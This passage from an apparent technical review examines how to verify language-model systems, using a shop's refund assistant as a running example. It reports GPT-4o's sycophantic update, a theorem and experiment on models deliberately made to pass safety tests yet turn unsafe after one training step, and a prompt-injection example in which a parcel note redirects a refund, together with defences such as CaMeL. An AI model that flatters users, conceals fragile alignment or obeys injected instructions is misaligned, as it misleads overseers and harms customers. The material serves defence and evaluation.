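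Robustness to any one-word change can also be the wrong property to prove. If the network must choose a paragraph of the policy, changing "shoes" to "headphones" in a message should change its choice. A certificate that no one-word change alters the choice would then prove that the network gets one of the two messages wrong.

### The embedding gap

Regions in embedding space have the same problem, though it is less visible. Casadio and colleagues call it the embedding gap. Software can turn any sentence into a vector, but most vectors don't correspond to any sentence, and nobody can list the sentences that a region contains.

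One study examined a classifier that recognises when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human, a question some new laws would require chatbots to answer truthfully. The language model Vicuna rephrased one such question, "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?", as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which is no longer a question about what the chatbot is. If both sentences fall inside one region, a proof that the classifier labels everything in that region as asking whether the chatbot is human also shows that it mislabels the second sentence.

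A region can also leave out the sentences that matter. Smaller regions are easier to verify but contain fewer real sentences. Casadio and colleagues found this trade-off when they drew regions of a fixed size around each example. A verifier could succeed on nearly all of these regions, yet the results would apply to almost nothing users type.

Their alternative starts with variants of a sentence, made by adding typos, changing words or rephrasing it completely. They convert the variants into vectors and draw the smallest box that holds them all. They also rotate the box so that it fits more closely. They use a box because the tightest possible shape would take too long to calculate in so many dimensions.

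They tested this on two sets of short texts:

- R-U-A-Robot has 6,800 messages. In 2,720 the user is asking whether the system is human, in 3,400 the user isn't, and 680 are ambiguous. They counted the ambiguous ones as questions about identity, to be on the safe side.
- The medical safety dataset has 1,417 medical and 1,500 other questions, which its creators collected from Reddit. A chatbot could use a classifier trained on it to avoid giving medical advice.

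The boxes built from variants were easier to verify than the fixed-size regions and more likely to contain new rephrasings, partly because of a better size and partly because of a better shape. During training, the team also searched each box for the points the network handled worst and corrected the network on them. This made the network easier to verify than standard training against attacks did, and more sophisticated variants gave a larger benefit.

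These results are useful, but they leave a statistical question that the proof doesn't answer. A box around twenty rephrasings covers another one only if its vector falls inside, and the team had to measure how often this happens by generating more sentences. The proof also starts from the vector, so it doesn't cover the software that converts the sentence into one.

The larger limitation is that these networks only sort text into a few classes, while the refund assistant writes its answers, choosing each token from a whole vocabulary.

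### Bounding the answers to one prompt

For a model that writes text, a verifier can fix the prompt and examine the probabilities of the possible answers. The tree search by Nazeri and colleagues did this but added up only the probabilities of harmful answers. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) adds up the probabilities of acceptable answers as well, so it can also show that a prompt is safe.

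BEAVER builds the same kind of tree, in which each path is a partial or complete response. At every step, it picks the most probable response it hasn't yet resolved. If the response is unfinished, it runs the model once to get the probability of every possible next token. If the response is complete, it uses the oracle to check whether the response satisfies the specification.

At any moment there are two bounds on the probability $P$ that the model's response is acceptable:

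$$\sum_{\text{satisfying}}\mu(s)\;\le\;P\;\le\;1-\sum_{\text{violating}}\mu(s)$$

where $\mu(s)$ is the probability of response $s$. The lower bound assumes that everything still unexplored will turn out badly, and the upper bound assumes that it will all turn out well.

Suppose the customer with the shoes asks how long she has, and "30 days" and "60 days" are single tokens.

| Step | Lower bound | Upper bound |
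|---|---|---|
| Run the model on the question: "30 days" has probability 0.75, "60 days" 0.20, everything else 0.05 | 0 | 1 |
| Extend "30 days": the answer ends there with probability 0.70 and continues with probability 0.05 | 0 | 1 |
| Check the finished answer "30 days", which satisfies the specification | 0.7 | 1 |
| Check "60 days", which violates it whatever follows | 0.7 | 0.8 |

The remaining 0.1 is unexplored and equals the gap between the bounds. The bounds are valid whether the search stops here or continues. As in the earlier tree search, they need no confidence level.

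A vocabulary can have 150,000 tokens, so BEAVER keeps only the more likely ones at each step. It still counts the discarded tokens' probability in the upper bound, as if all of them could lead to acceptable answers, so the bounds stay sound.

Wadhwa and colleagues prove that extending the most probable partial response first takes the fewest extensions needed to resolve every response with a probability above some tolerance, such as 0.001. Any search that does this must extend every partial response above the tolerance, and theirs extends only those. The theorem doesn't imply that their search is the fastest way to find out whether a model breaks a given limit, since a search that targeted bad answers might find them sooner. In their tests, though, two other selection rules needed 1.3 to 2.4 times as many runs of the model and changed the number of prompts found risky by at most two in 300.

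### What BEAVER certified

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open models with 4 to 70 billion weights, from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. The models had to complete an email address from the leaked Enron archive, continue a C or C++ program cut off just before an insecure line, or finish a toxic sentence. Each task had 300 prompts, all with added instructions that pushed the model towards a bad answer.

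A prompt counted as risky if the upper bound on the share of acceptable answers was below 90%, and as safe if the lower bound was at least 90%. The table combines the results for the five models, for a total of 1,500 verdicts per task.

| Task | Longest response | Risky | Safe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 16 tokens | 768 | 641 | 91 |
| Insecure code | 32 tokens | 592 | 214 | 694 |
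| Toxic text | 32 tokens | 969 | 218 | 313 |

BEAVER certified about 24% of all prompts as safe and left another 24% undecided. On toxic text, 216 of the 218 safe verdicts were for the two Qwen3 models.

A prompt counts as "safe" here even if the model gives a bad answer 10% of the time, but the shop wants a rate of 1 in 10,000. To certify that rate for one message, the lower bound would have to reach 99.99%. On code and toxic text, BEAVER discarded unlikely tokens that held about 2% of the probability on average. That alone would keep the lower bound below 99.99% on a typical prompt, so the shop would need much slower settings.

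On toxic text, BEAVER certified up to 7.6 times as many prompts risky as a sampling method did. On code the ratio was 1.2. On email addresses the two methods found almost the same number, but sampling needed about 13 times as many runs of the model.

The 7.6 is easy to misread because it comes from comparing BEAVER with a method poorly suited to this task. That method draws answers at random and adds up the exact probabilities of the different ones it has seen, but a toxic sentence can be written in thousands of ways, each of them rare. Simply counting toxic answers would work much better. If the true rate were 10%, the chance of seeing at least 7 toxic answers in 10 random draws would be below 1 in 100,000. BEAVER's own bounds show that, for three of the models, at least 61% of the answers were toxic on average, so counting would have exposed most of these prompts quickly. Counting gives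 a confidence level and BEAVER gives certainty, but the difference matters little at such odds.

Wadhwa and colleagues conclude that sampling can miss rare violations. That is true, but an experiment with a 10% threshold isn't evidence for it.

The BEAVER team also compared its method with that of Nazeri and colleagues, on 50 prompts for each of two tasks and two models. With the same budget, BEAVER certified more prompts as risky every time, with results ranging from 8 against 6 to 47 against 20. The team had written its own version of the rival program, so an independent comparison would be welcome.

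Because the 300 prompts were a random sample, the results also apply to the whole collection of email prompts they came from. With 95% confidence, every model is risky on at least 42% of that collection. There is no matching upper limit, since some undecided prompts may be risky too.

### Longer answers

A search takes only about two minutes per prompt on code and toxic text, but long answers are a problem. Suppose a model has two equally likely choices for every token. After 20 tokens there are about a million possible answers, each with a probability of about one in a million. After 100 tokens, the length of a short paragraph, there are about $10^{30}$. The search can't resolve a useful share of them, even if every one states the 30-day rule correctly and politely.

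This affects safe verdicts the most, because at the 90% threshold BEAVER has to find good answers whose probabilities add up to 90% to call a prompt safe, while bad answers adding up to just over 10% are enough to call it risky. For one Qwen3 model on the code task, lowering the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 reduced the undecided prompts from 176 to 99, and most of the newly settled ones were safe. But each prompt then took about 6,100 model runs instead of 220.

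Verification is harder for models that reason before they answer, because the reasoning may run to thousands of tokens. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled the reasoning and searched only the short answer after it. Their bounds are exact for each sampled piece of reasoning, but any claim about the model's reasoning in general is statistical. On code, the draft inside the reasoning often passed the security check even though the answer was certified risky. In the cases they examined, the draft passed because it stopped before the insecure line.

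The proof also applies only to sampling at temperature 1, and using it requires access to the model's token probabilities, so the shop couldn't use it on a model rented through an interface that doesn't provide them. When the team repeated one experiment with a larger budget, some counts shifted by one or two prompts, partly because the serving software returned slightly different probabilities each time. The effect is small, but a proof about exact numbers should allow for it.

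### Model checking

Model checking is an older technique that treats a system as a set of states with transitions between them. A program called a model checker then calculates whether, or how probably, the system can reach a state of a certain kind. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, applied it to text by making every partial response a state. PCTL is a temporal logic with probabilities. In it, the shop could ask for

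$$P(\mathbf{F}\;\textit{invented term})$$

which is the probability that the response contains an invented term at some point.

The tool LLMCHECKER limits the number of states by keeping only the most probable tokens at each step, until they reach a set share of the probability or a maximum number. It groups all the others into a single "rest" state, which it does not explore further. In one test, several models continued the phrase "The player won because" for five tokens, with the share set to 80% and the maximum to 15 tokens per step. For Mistral-7B, LLMCHECKER found a 3.65% probability of text that leaned male and a 0.3% probability of text that leaned female. Computing the male figure alone took 255,085 states and more than 13 hours.

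The longest outputs in the experiments had ten tokens, and the largest models had 7 billion weights. The results also leave out the probability discarded at each step. If each step keeps only 80%, as little as a third may remain after five steps, and the rest is unchecked. Gross and colleagues state that they verify a restricted version of text generation, so a result of zero doesn't show that the model itself never produces biased text. BEAVER addresses this problem by including the discarded probability in its upper bound, and LLMCHECKER could report a second bound in the same way.

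### Translating a transformer into an automaton

Agarwal and colleagues want to replace the language model with a weighted automaton, which is easier to analyse. A weighted automaton is a machine with a finite number of states and a number on every transition between them. It computes a value for a text by multiplying the numbers along each path that spells out the text, then adding the products. Computer scientists have long had algorithms for comparing such machines and checking them against rules.

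The first step of the translation expresses an attention layer as a machine that reads one token at a time. The layer computes a weighted average over the earlier tokens, and the machine can compute the same average by keeping running totals of the weighted sum and the weights. The weights depend on the last token, so unless that token is given in advance, the machine needs separate totals for each possibility. The second step builds a table with a row for every way a text can begin, a column for every way it can end, and the model's value for the combined text in each cell. If the rows follow a few underlying patterns, a standard calculation turns the table into an automaton with few states. If the rows follow those patterns only roughly, the automaton is an approximation, and Agarwal and colleagues bound its error.

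The size of the table makes this impractical. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about $10^{10}$ possible two-token beginnings and as many endings, so the table has $10^{20}$ cells for texts of just four tokens. The theorem also covers only a single attention layer, while current models have dozens of more complicated ones. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tried the method on a real transformer because it requires too much computation. They suggest that random sampling or the regularities of real attention might reduce the amount needed.

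### Computation and specification

Faster computers would relax some of these limits, but not by much. With two plausible choices per token, a machine a thousand times as fast could search answers only about ten tokens longer. Better methods could help more. For example, a verifier could treat every wording of the 30-day rule as one answer, which would greatly shrink the search tree. But someone would then have to define when two wordings mean the same thing, which is a specification problem.

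With unlimited computing power, a verifier could calculate the exact probability that a model's response gets a toxicity score below 0.5 from Detoxify, the classifier BEAVER used as its oracle for toxic text. But the result would still reflect Detoxify's mistakes. Wadhwa and colleagues reply that benchmarks and red-team tests use the same oracles, so all of them suffer if the oracles are unreliable. That is fair, but readers are likely to trust a proof more than a benchmark score, and the proof justifies that extra trust only in the arithmetic. More computing power wouldn't close the embedding gap either. Even if a verifier could instantly check any box in embedding space, someone would still have to decide which sentences belong in it.

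A design can reduce both kinds of limit at once. Suppose the assistant only picks one of the policy's forty paragraphs, and each paragraph has a single-token number. One run of the model then gives the exact probability of every possible answer to a message, with no tree to search. The specification for that message is also simple, because an employee can mark the right paragraph. The shop could calculate the chance of a wrong choice for each message in its sample, instead of drawing one answer and checking it. It would still need the sample, because this calculation covers one message at a time and the shop doesn't know what its customers will write next.

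## Model updates and evidence from inside the model

Every guarantee applies to a specific system, and the shop's vendor can change that system overnight. Fine-tuning and compression (such as quantization) alter the weights. New serving software (the programs that run the model for many users at once) may keep the weights the same but do the arithmetic in a different order. After any of these changes, the shop's 41,000 checked messages are evidence about the previous version of the assistant.

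Some guarantees still hold after a model update. For example, later fine-tuning on other data can't weaken VaultGemma's privacy bound. But the refund promise is about the model's answers, which may change in a new version.

### Updates under an unchanged name

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began updating the version of GPT-4o behind ChatGPT, and it finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic in that it flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. The company changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about a day. Within five days, the name "GPT-4o" had referred to the old model, the new model, and the new model with a different system prompt.

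Before launch, OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. Its early explanation was that several changes had each looked beneficial when tested alone but caused the problem in combination. One of them rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

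This happened because OpenAI didn't test for the right thing, not because of a limit on what tests can find. Its written rules already discouraged sycophancy, but none of its launch tests measured it. A suitable test would probably have caught the problem, since the company noticed it within two days of ordinary use.

Even an unchanged model version can give different answers to the same message. Computers round their results, so the order of additions matters. A machine that keeps three digits gets 100 from 100 + 0.4 + 0.4, but 101 if it adds the small numbers first. The chips that run language models do many additions at once, and the order can vary. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the software picks, and the rest of the answer continues from that token. Setting the temperature to 0 therefore doesn't guarantee identical answers. For this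 reason, *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024) repeated a mathematics test 20 times with a temperature of 0 and a fixed random seed, and reported the accuracy as a range.

*Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) had GPT-5 write test cases for 43 software requirements, three times with the same prompt. The number of valid test cases changed between runs for 10 of the requirements, but the overall success rate was always close to 96%. GPT-5 doesn't let users set the temperature, so some of this variation may be ordinary sampling. A bound on an average failure rate can still hold despite such variation if the assistant runs the same way in the test as in use. But if a customer says the assistant made a 60-day offer, the shop can't disprove the claim by sending the same message again and getting "30 days".

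### A theorem about the next update

*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) contains the workshop proof mentioned at the start, that testing outputs can't guarantee behaviour after an update. It starts with a set of forbidden input-output pairs, like the shop's set $F$. A model is aligned if it never produces a forbidden pair, and robustly aligned for a given update dataset if this remains true after one step of training on that data.

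Alignment before the update provably doesn't imply robust alignment, for any choice of forbidden pairs and update data that meets a few technical conditions. Two models can give the same output for every possible input before the update, so a tester couldn't tell them apart by sending messages, yet only one of them produces a forbidden pair afterward.

A network with two weights shows the core of the argument. It computes

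$$f(x)=w_2w_1x$$

and the update uses a single example, with input 1 and target 2. The loss is half the squared error, $\tfrac12(f(1)-2)^2$, and the step size is 0.1. Suppose the weights multiply to 1, so that the network outputs 1 and its error is −1. One training step then adds $0.1\,w_2$ to $w_1$ and $0.1\,w_1$ to $w_2$.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights $(w_1,w_2)$ before | (1, 1) | (10, 0.1) |
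| Output for input 1 before | 1 | 1 |
| Weights after | (1.1, 1.1) | (10.01, 1.1) |
| Output for input 1 after | 1.21 | 11.01 |

Before the update, both networks return whatever number they receive, so no test can distinguish them. If outputs above 10 are forbidden for input 1, only network B breaks the rule afterwards. For any two weights that multiply to 1, the output after the update is

$$1.01+0.1\,(w_1^2+w_2^2)$$

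A test measures only the product of the weights, but the result of the update depends on their squares. Weights of 100 and 0.01 would also pass every test, but the same update would give an output of about 1,001.

Compression can also make the two networks behave differently. If software rounds the weights to whole numbers to save memory, network A works as before, but network B's weights become 10 and 0, so it outputs 0 for every input.

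The proof uses the same freedom in a larger network, where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are tables of weights. For any invertible matrix $A$,

$$W_2W_1=(W_2A)(A^{-1}W_1)$$

so changing $A$ leaves every output the same but alters the effect of the next training step. With at least two inputs and two hidden neurons, some choice of $A$ makes a single step produce any forbidden output for a given input. The network must make some error on the update data, since otherwise the step changes nothing. Bakman and colleagues also prove that the number of forbidden pairs a network can conceal in this way may grow in proportion to its number of hidden neurons.

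The formal definition of robust alignment is stricter than it needs to be, because it requires the model to stay aligned at every step size. Even network A fails that requirement, since a step size of 2.32 takes its output to about 11.02. But the proof works with one fixed step size, so the theorem doesn't depend on the stricter requirement.

The theorem's main practical limit is that it applies only to tests done before the update. Anyone who retests network B afterwards will immediately see 11.01.

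### Does ordinary training produce fragile models?

The theorem proves that fragile networks exist, but not that developers are likely to create one by accident. To test whether a language model could behave this way, Bakman and colleagues deliberately made fragile versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B. They then trained the fragile models and the originals for one step on harmless data. The table shows how often a judging model rated Llama's responses to AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, as safe.

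| Data used for the update | Original Llama | Fragile Llama |
|---|---|---|
| No update | 97.5% | 95.4% |
| General instructions (Alpaca) | 97.3% | 8.5% |
| Different examples from Alpaca | 97.3% | 9.4% |
| General instructions (Dolly) | 98.7% | 22.3% |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 97.5% | 92.3% |

Both models would have passed an ordinary safety test before the update. Afterwards, the fragile one gave mostly unsafe responses, unless the update data was school maths. The team also could not produce the effect with training steps a tenth as large.

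Bakman and colleagues induced this fragility and don't claim that it commonly arises in ordinary training. The original Llama's score hardly moved, which is some evidence that it doesn't. They suspect that milder forms occur naturally, perhaps after many updates, and they cite earlier work that supports this. For example, Xie and colleagues (2025) found that overfitting a model to as few as ten harmless examples can undo its safety training.

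They also acknowledge that, unlike the theorem's networks, their fragile language models did not behave exactly like the originals, so a thorough enough test might have exposed them. They reply that somebody who knows a benchmark in advance can prepare a model to pass it. That is a serious concern if the shop distrusts its vendor. If the vendor is honest, the experiment shows that the failure is possible but not how likely it is.

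### The argument for looking inside

If two models agree on every output, an inspector can tell which is fragile only by looking inside them. In the toy example, the inspector can read the weights and add up their squares. If the total is at most 4, the update can't push the output above 1.41. This guarantees a limit on the updated model's output before the update is made, which no test of outputs could do. Such a bound would be much harder to calculate for a real model, with billions of weights and an update of many steps.

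However, this argument depends more on having access to the weights than on understanding them. An inspector who knows which update is planned can apply it to a copy of the model and test the result. A bound like the one on the squares is necessary only if the update is unknown or nobody will be able to test the model afterwards.

Gupta and colleagues make a broader case for internal evidence and cite studies in which it disagreed with the outputs. Cao and colleagues (2022) compared fairness measures based on a model's internal representations with measures based on its outputs and found that the two kinds disagreed, so a model could look fair by one and unfair by the other. The disagreement alone doesn't establish which measure to trust. The shop's Spanish-speaking customers are harmed when the assistant wrongly refuses a refund, and the output measure is closer to that harm. The internal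 measure would matter more if it predicted which models become unfair after an update, but the disagreement doesn't show that it does.

Unlearning is a stronger example, because the property concerns what the model contains. If a customer asks the shop to delete her phone number from a fine-tuned assistant, she presumably wants it gone from the weights. Internal evidence from Hong's unlearning study showed that it may still be there even when it doesn't appear in the outputs, so testing only whether the assistant outputs the number could give false reassurance. Bakman and colleagues cite a related result by Hu and colleagues (2025), in which models regained deleted knowledge after fine-tuning on different but related data.

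### When internal evidence misleads

Internal measurements need to be valid too. Sahoo's probes, for example, detected the format of the task instead of the reasoning. Suppose the shop trains a probe to detect when the assistant is about to invent a refund term, and most of its examples of invented terms come from gift-card questions. The probe could score well just by detecting those questions. It would then raise false alarms on correct gift-card answers and miss the 60-day error about shoes.

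Researchers can get causal evidence by editing a model's activations while it runs and observing how the answer changes. In a paper at the 2026 workshop, Bugaud found that edits to a single layer easily corrupted the recall of facts but rarely repaired it. Gupta and colleagues take this as a sign of an asymmetry in how models store knowledge, but it may also reflect that most complicated systems are easier to break than to repair. An edit that makes the assistant forget the 30-day rule shows that the answer depends on the edited activations, but not that the rule is stored there. An edit that reliably corrected a wrong return period would be more convincing evidence of where the rule is stored, though Bugaud's result suggests that such edits are rare.

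Many researchers now take another approach and train a second network that translates the model's activations into a short list of features people can read. One feature might respond to text about diseases and another to text about offices. An auditor could then check which features are active when a request arrives. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether these features stay the same when somebody rewords a sentence. They compared the 20 most active features before and after the rewording in five families of small open models.

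Replacing one word with a synonym left the two lists with roughly 11 to 18 features in common on average, depending on the model and the type of translating network. Having a language model rephrase the whole sentence reduced this to between 5 and 14. In one example, features about growing a pathogen were replaced by features about workplace culture, so an auditor relying on the features would have let the request through.

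The features may sometimes have changed because the model's computation changed, rather than because of a fault in the translating network. In GPT-2, one of the models tested, 21% of the one-word changes also altered the model's prediction of the next token. Ladner and Althoff therefore used formal verification to bound the difference between part of a model and its translation over a whole region of activations. They found a substantial gap throughout GPT-2, generally larger in later layers. Retraining one translating network with verification in mind reduced the bound by about 90%, but they could still prove stability for only two or three of the top 20 features.

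Their proofs cover one layer at a time. Connecting them requires the activations leaving each layer to stay within the range that the next layer's proof covers, and for one layer of GPT-2 that range was about five times too small. Even a perfect translation could lack a feature for something dangerous. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar approach to attention, certifying, for example, whether the tokens that receive the most attention stay the same for every small change to the input within a stated region.

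### Compact proofs

A more demanding way to test an explanation of a model's internals is to use it to prove how well the model performs. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that turns such an explanation into a proven lower bound on the model's accuracy, the share of all possible inputs that it gets right. A better explanation should lead to a proof that needs less computation or a bound that is closer to the true accuracy.

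Researchers trained 151 tiny transformers, each with about 8,300 weights, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are $64^4$ possible inputs, or about 17 million, so a computer can try them all. The models were right on 99.92% of inputs on average, which gave the researchers an exact figure to compare with their shorter proofs.

The models give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it, then copy whatever received the most attention. If the input contains 40 and 30, the 40 gets more than 200,000 times as much attention as the 30, and the model outputs 40. Near ties are harder. For the input 39, 39, 39, 40, the 40 gets only about 53% of the attention.

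This explanation allows a proof to skip most inputs. Attention takes a weighted average, so a mixture of several smaller numbers can't push the model further toward a wrong answer than the worst of them could alone. The proof therefore only needs to check inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. Proofs that use more of the explanation skip further cases by assuming the worst about whatever they don't calculate. The table shows the average results for four of the 102 strategies the team tried.

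| Proof strategy | Arithmetic operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group the smaller numbers together | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also simplify the calculation of attention | 2 million | 31.6% |

The second strategy needs about four million times less computation than trying every input and loses less than five percentage points of accuracy. The shorter proofs are still valid, but a guarantee of 31.6% accuracy is of little use for a model that is almost always right.

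Compact proofs are also easy to redo after a model is updated. Each one combines a calculation on a particular set of weights with a theorem that the calculation never overstates accuracy, whatever the weights are. Gross and colleagues could therefore apply the same strategies to all 151 models, which had started training from different random weights. A developer who updated one of these models could run the calculation again in moments. If the update had changed how the model works, the new bound would probably be lower, but it would still be valid.

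### How far the proofs have scaled

The main obstacle is that small errors accumulate. Whenever an explanation simplifies part of a model, the proof has to allow for the worst effect of the difference. Suppose each layer can double any error it receives and adds a new error of 0.01. After one layer the total is at most 0.01, but after ten it could be as much as

$$0.01\times(2^{10}-1)\approx10.2$$

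In practice, many of the errors may cancel out, but the proof can't rely on this without an explanation of why they do. When Gross and colleagues separately simplified several matrices in a model with only one layer, the error the proof had to allow for was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the proof guaranteed nothing useful.

Later work has extended the method to other small networks. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explained the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a component that transforms each token's activations separately and that Gross and colleagues had left out of their models. The network's task was modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a 12-hour clock, so 9 + 5 = 2. The aim was a proof whose length grows only with the number of weights, so that it wouldn't require running the network on every input.

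In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied networks that combine two reorderings of five objects into one. There are 120 reorderings, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. Their proof ran three times as fast as trying every input, and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained. The speed-up is modest, but the proofs were also useful for judging explanations. Two earlier teams had published different accounts of how these networks work, and Wu and colleagues could not get a useful accuracy guarantee from either.

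All these proofs required researchers to work out each network's mechanism by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tried to automate this step with crosscoders, which are networks that describe many layers of a model with a single set of features. The main test model had about 33 million weights and wrote simple children's stories. The method gave meaningful bounds within single MLP layers, but none for the model as a whole, because the errors were too large. The errors arose partly because several features act on the same neuron at once. Penalising this during training made the features much easier to treat separately, though the crosscoder reproduced the model's activations less accurately when the penalty was strong.

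In two years, the method has gone from whole models with a few thousand weights to parts of a model with 33 million. The smallest model in the shop's price range probably has billions of weights.

### Verifying "mechanistically and not just behaviorally"

Gupta and colleagues end their review by asking researchers to verify critical properties "mechanistically and not just behaviorally". This is a reasonable research goal, because internal evidence can expose knowledge that unlearning has only hidden and can in principle support a guarantee about future updates. But someone who has to approve a system this year can't rely on such verification, because it doesn't yet exist for language models of useful size.

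A mechanistic proof for the shop would still depend on an oracle and on assumptions about future messages. Gross and colleagues avoided both problems because "the largest of four numbers" has an exact definition and every input was equally likely.

Testing each new version is a better use of the shop's money. Checking the answers to 41,000 messages could take about 680 hours, at a minute per answer. But if the assistant only picks one of the policy's forty paragraphs, and staff have already recorded whether each earlier choice was right, they need to check only the choices that differ. If the new version picks the same paragraph for 98% of the messages, staff have 820 left to check, which takes about 14 hours. The shop can reuse the old messages if its policy and customers haven't changed and the vendor hasn't used those messages to adjust the model.

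All this depends on the notice of changes that the shop's contract should require, since the name of the model may stay the same.

The developer of an open model has a harder problem, because thousands of people may fine-tune the weights after release and many of them won't repeat the safety tests. The developer should apply a range of likely updates to a copy and test the results, but that covers only the updates it thought of. A proof that no small update could make the model unsafe would be very valuable, but the theorem rules out getting one from outputs alone.

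## Guarantees from the software around the model

The refund assistant is an ordinary program that calls a language model, and engineers can prove things about the program without understanding the model. They assume that the model might output anything, then show that the program keeps a property anyway. If $A[M]$ is the assistant running with model $M$, they prove that

$$A[M]\ \text{satisfies the specification for every possible } M$$

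Such a proof covers every message, including an attacker's, and remains valid if the vendor retrains, compresses or replaces the model. But it works only for properties that ordinary software can enforce.

### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding acts at the point where the software draws the next token. A separate program works out which tokens could still lead to a permitted answer and sets the probability of all the others to zero. The software then rescales the rest so that they add up to one:

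$$P'(x_t)=\frac{P(x_t)}{\sum_{x\in\text{permitted}}P(x)}$$

The rules are usually written as a grammar, a formal description of the permitted strings. The shop's grammar might allow only "You can return this within" followed by a period from the policy, such as 30 days for shoes or 14 days for sale items. Suppose a customer asks about shoes, and the model gives "30" a probability of 0.70, "60" 0.25 and "14" 0.05. Masking "60" raises "30" to 0.93 and "14" to 0.07. The customer can no longer be told "60 days", but is slightly more likely to be given the period for sale items.

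Masking can also produce an answer to which the model assigned a very low probability. Suppose the policy contains "thirty days" for shoes and "three months" for faulty goods, and the model's most probable answer is "three weeks", which the policy doesn't contain. The mask allows "three" because "three months" begins with it, but then blocks "weeks", so the model can only continue with "months".

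| Answer | Model's own probability | Masking each token | Redrawing whole answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirty days | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.93 |
| Three weeks | 0.57 | 0 | 0 |
| Three months | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.07 |

The last column shows the results when the software draws complete answers without a mask, then discards and redraws any that break the rules. Both methods give the same guarantee. Redrawing is slower but, unlike masking, keeps the model's relative probabilities among the permitted answers.

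Rules can also cover the sequence of an agent's actions, such as looking up a purchase before refunding it. Dantas and colleagues describe Agent-C, which translates such rules into logic and uses a solver to check each tool call against them as the model writes it. In tests on retail and airline tasks, compliance with the rules rose to 100% for both GPT-5 (from 83.7%) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (from 77.4%). GPT-5 also completed 70.6% of tasks, up from 66.1%, because Agent-C makes the model produce a permitted call instead of a forbidden one. The task completion rate is the more informative result because no proof covers it, whereas the design should give 100% compliance if the rules and the solver are correct.

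### Access and information-flow rules

Access rules limit what reaches the model. In least-privilege retrieval, the software gives the model only the records that the logged-in customer may see. The database must take the customer's identity from the login, because the model could supply the wrong one.

Let $D$ and $D'$ be two versions of the shop's database that differ only in other customers' records. The model receives the same input either way, so for any set $S$ of answers

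$$\Pr[\text{answer}\in S\mid D]=\Pr[\text{answer}\in S\mid D']$$

This rule provides differential privacy with $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ both zero, so the answers reveal nothing about other customers' records. That guarantee is far stronger than VaultGemma's, and it barely limits the assistant, which rarely needs those records. But the rule covers only the database, so if the shop fine-tuned the model on old chats, the weights could still leak them.

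The same kind of filter helps against ghost context. If the software looks up the customer's order and gives the model only the policy for shoes, the model can't quote the paragraph about electronics from its prompt.

Information-flow rules also control where data may go afterwards. They matter most when an assistant reads text written by strangers, because models don't reliably distinguish data from instructions. In an attack called prompt injection, someone might attach a note to a returned parcel that instructs the assistant to send the refund to a different account.

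Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues designed a system called CaMeL against these attacks, and described it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It works as follows:

1. One model, which sees the user's request but none of the outside text, writes a short program to carry it out.
2. A second model, which can't use any tools, reads the outside text and extracts values from it, such as a date.
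3. An interpreter runs the program and keeps track of where each value came from and who may see it.
4. Before each action, the interpreter checks the values against rules, such as "the refund account must come from the order record".

The parcel note could still make the second model extract the wrong reason for the return, but it couldn't add a payment to the program or change the account. CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks with planted injections. Without the protection, the figure was 84%.

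Meta's LlamaFirewall relies mainly on detectors instead. According to Dantas and colleagues, it cut the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo by 90%, to 1.75%. That is a good mitigation, but an attacker who made 100 independent attempts at that rate would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once.

CaMeL's guarantee depends on its rules, which somebody has to write and maintain. CaMeL is also designed for a trusted user, but the shop can't trust every customer, because some may ask for money they aren't owed. The shop would need rules that apply to every customer, such as sending refunds only to the original card and never refunding more than the purchase price.

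### Code and claims that carry a proof

A model can also write part of the assistant itself, provided that the code comes with a proof that other software checks. A person first approves a formal specification. The model then writes a program and a proof that the program meets the specification. A small, trusted checker checks each step of the proof, and the shop runs the program only if the checker accepts the proof.

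This works because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. The model may make many failed attempts, but the shop needs to trust only the specification, the checker and the software that runs the result. For the refund calculator, the specification could require that total refunds for an order never exceed the price paid, and that the refund deadline be the delivery date plus the period in the policy. An accepted proof shows that the calculator meets these requirements for every possible order, including one delivered on 29 February.

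DafnyPro, one of the systems in the review by Dantas and colleagues, uses a language model to write proofs for Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. It succeeded on 86% of the problems in its benchmark. Failures on the other 14% take up time but don't reduce safety, because the verifier rejects any proof it can't confirm. Another system, VeriGuard, has a model write a program that enforces a policy, verifies that program in advance, and then uses it to check an agent's actions as they happen.

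The assistant could attach a proof to a single answer in the same way. Suppose it states that the last day to return the shoes is 14 March. The model would have to supply the delivery date (12 February), the policy row and the calculation, and a checker would compare each with the database. Ordinary software would then write the sentence from a template, so the wording couldn't differ from the checked claim.

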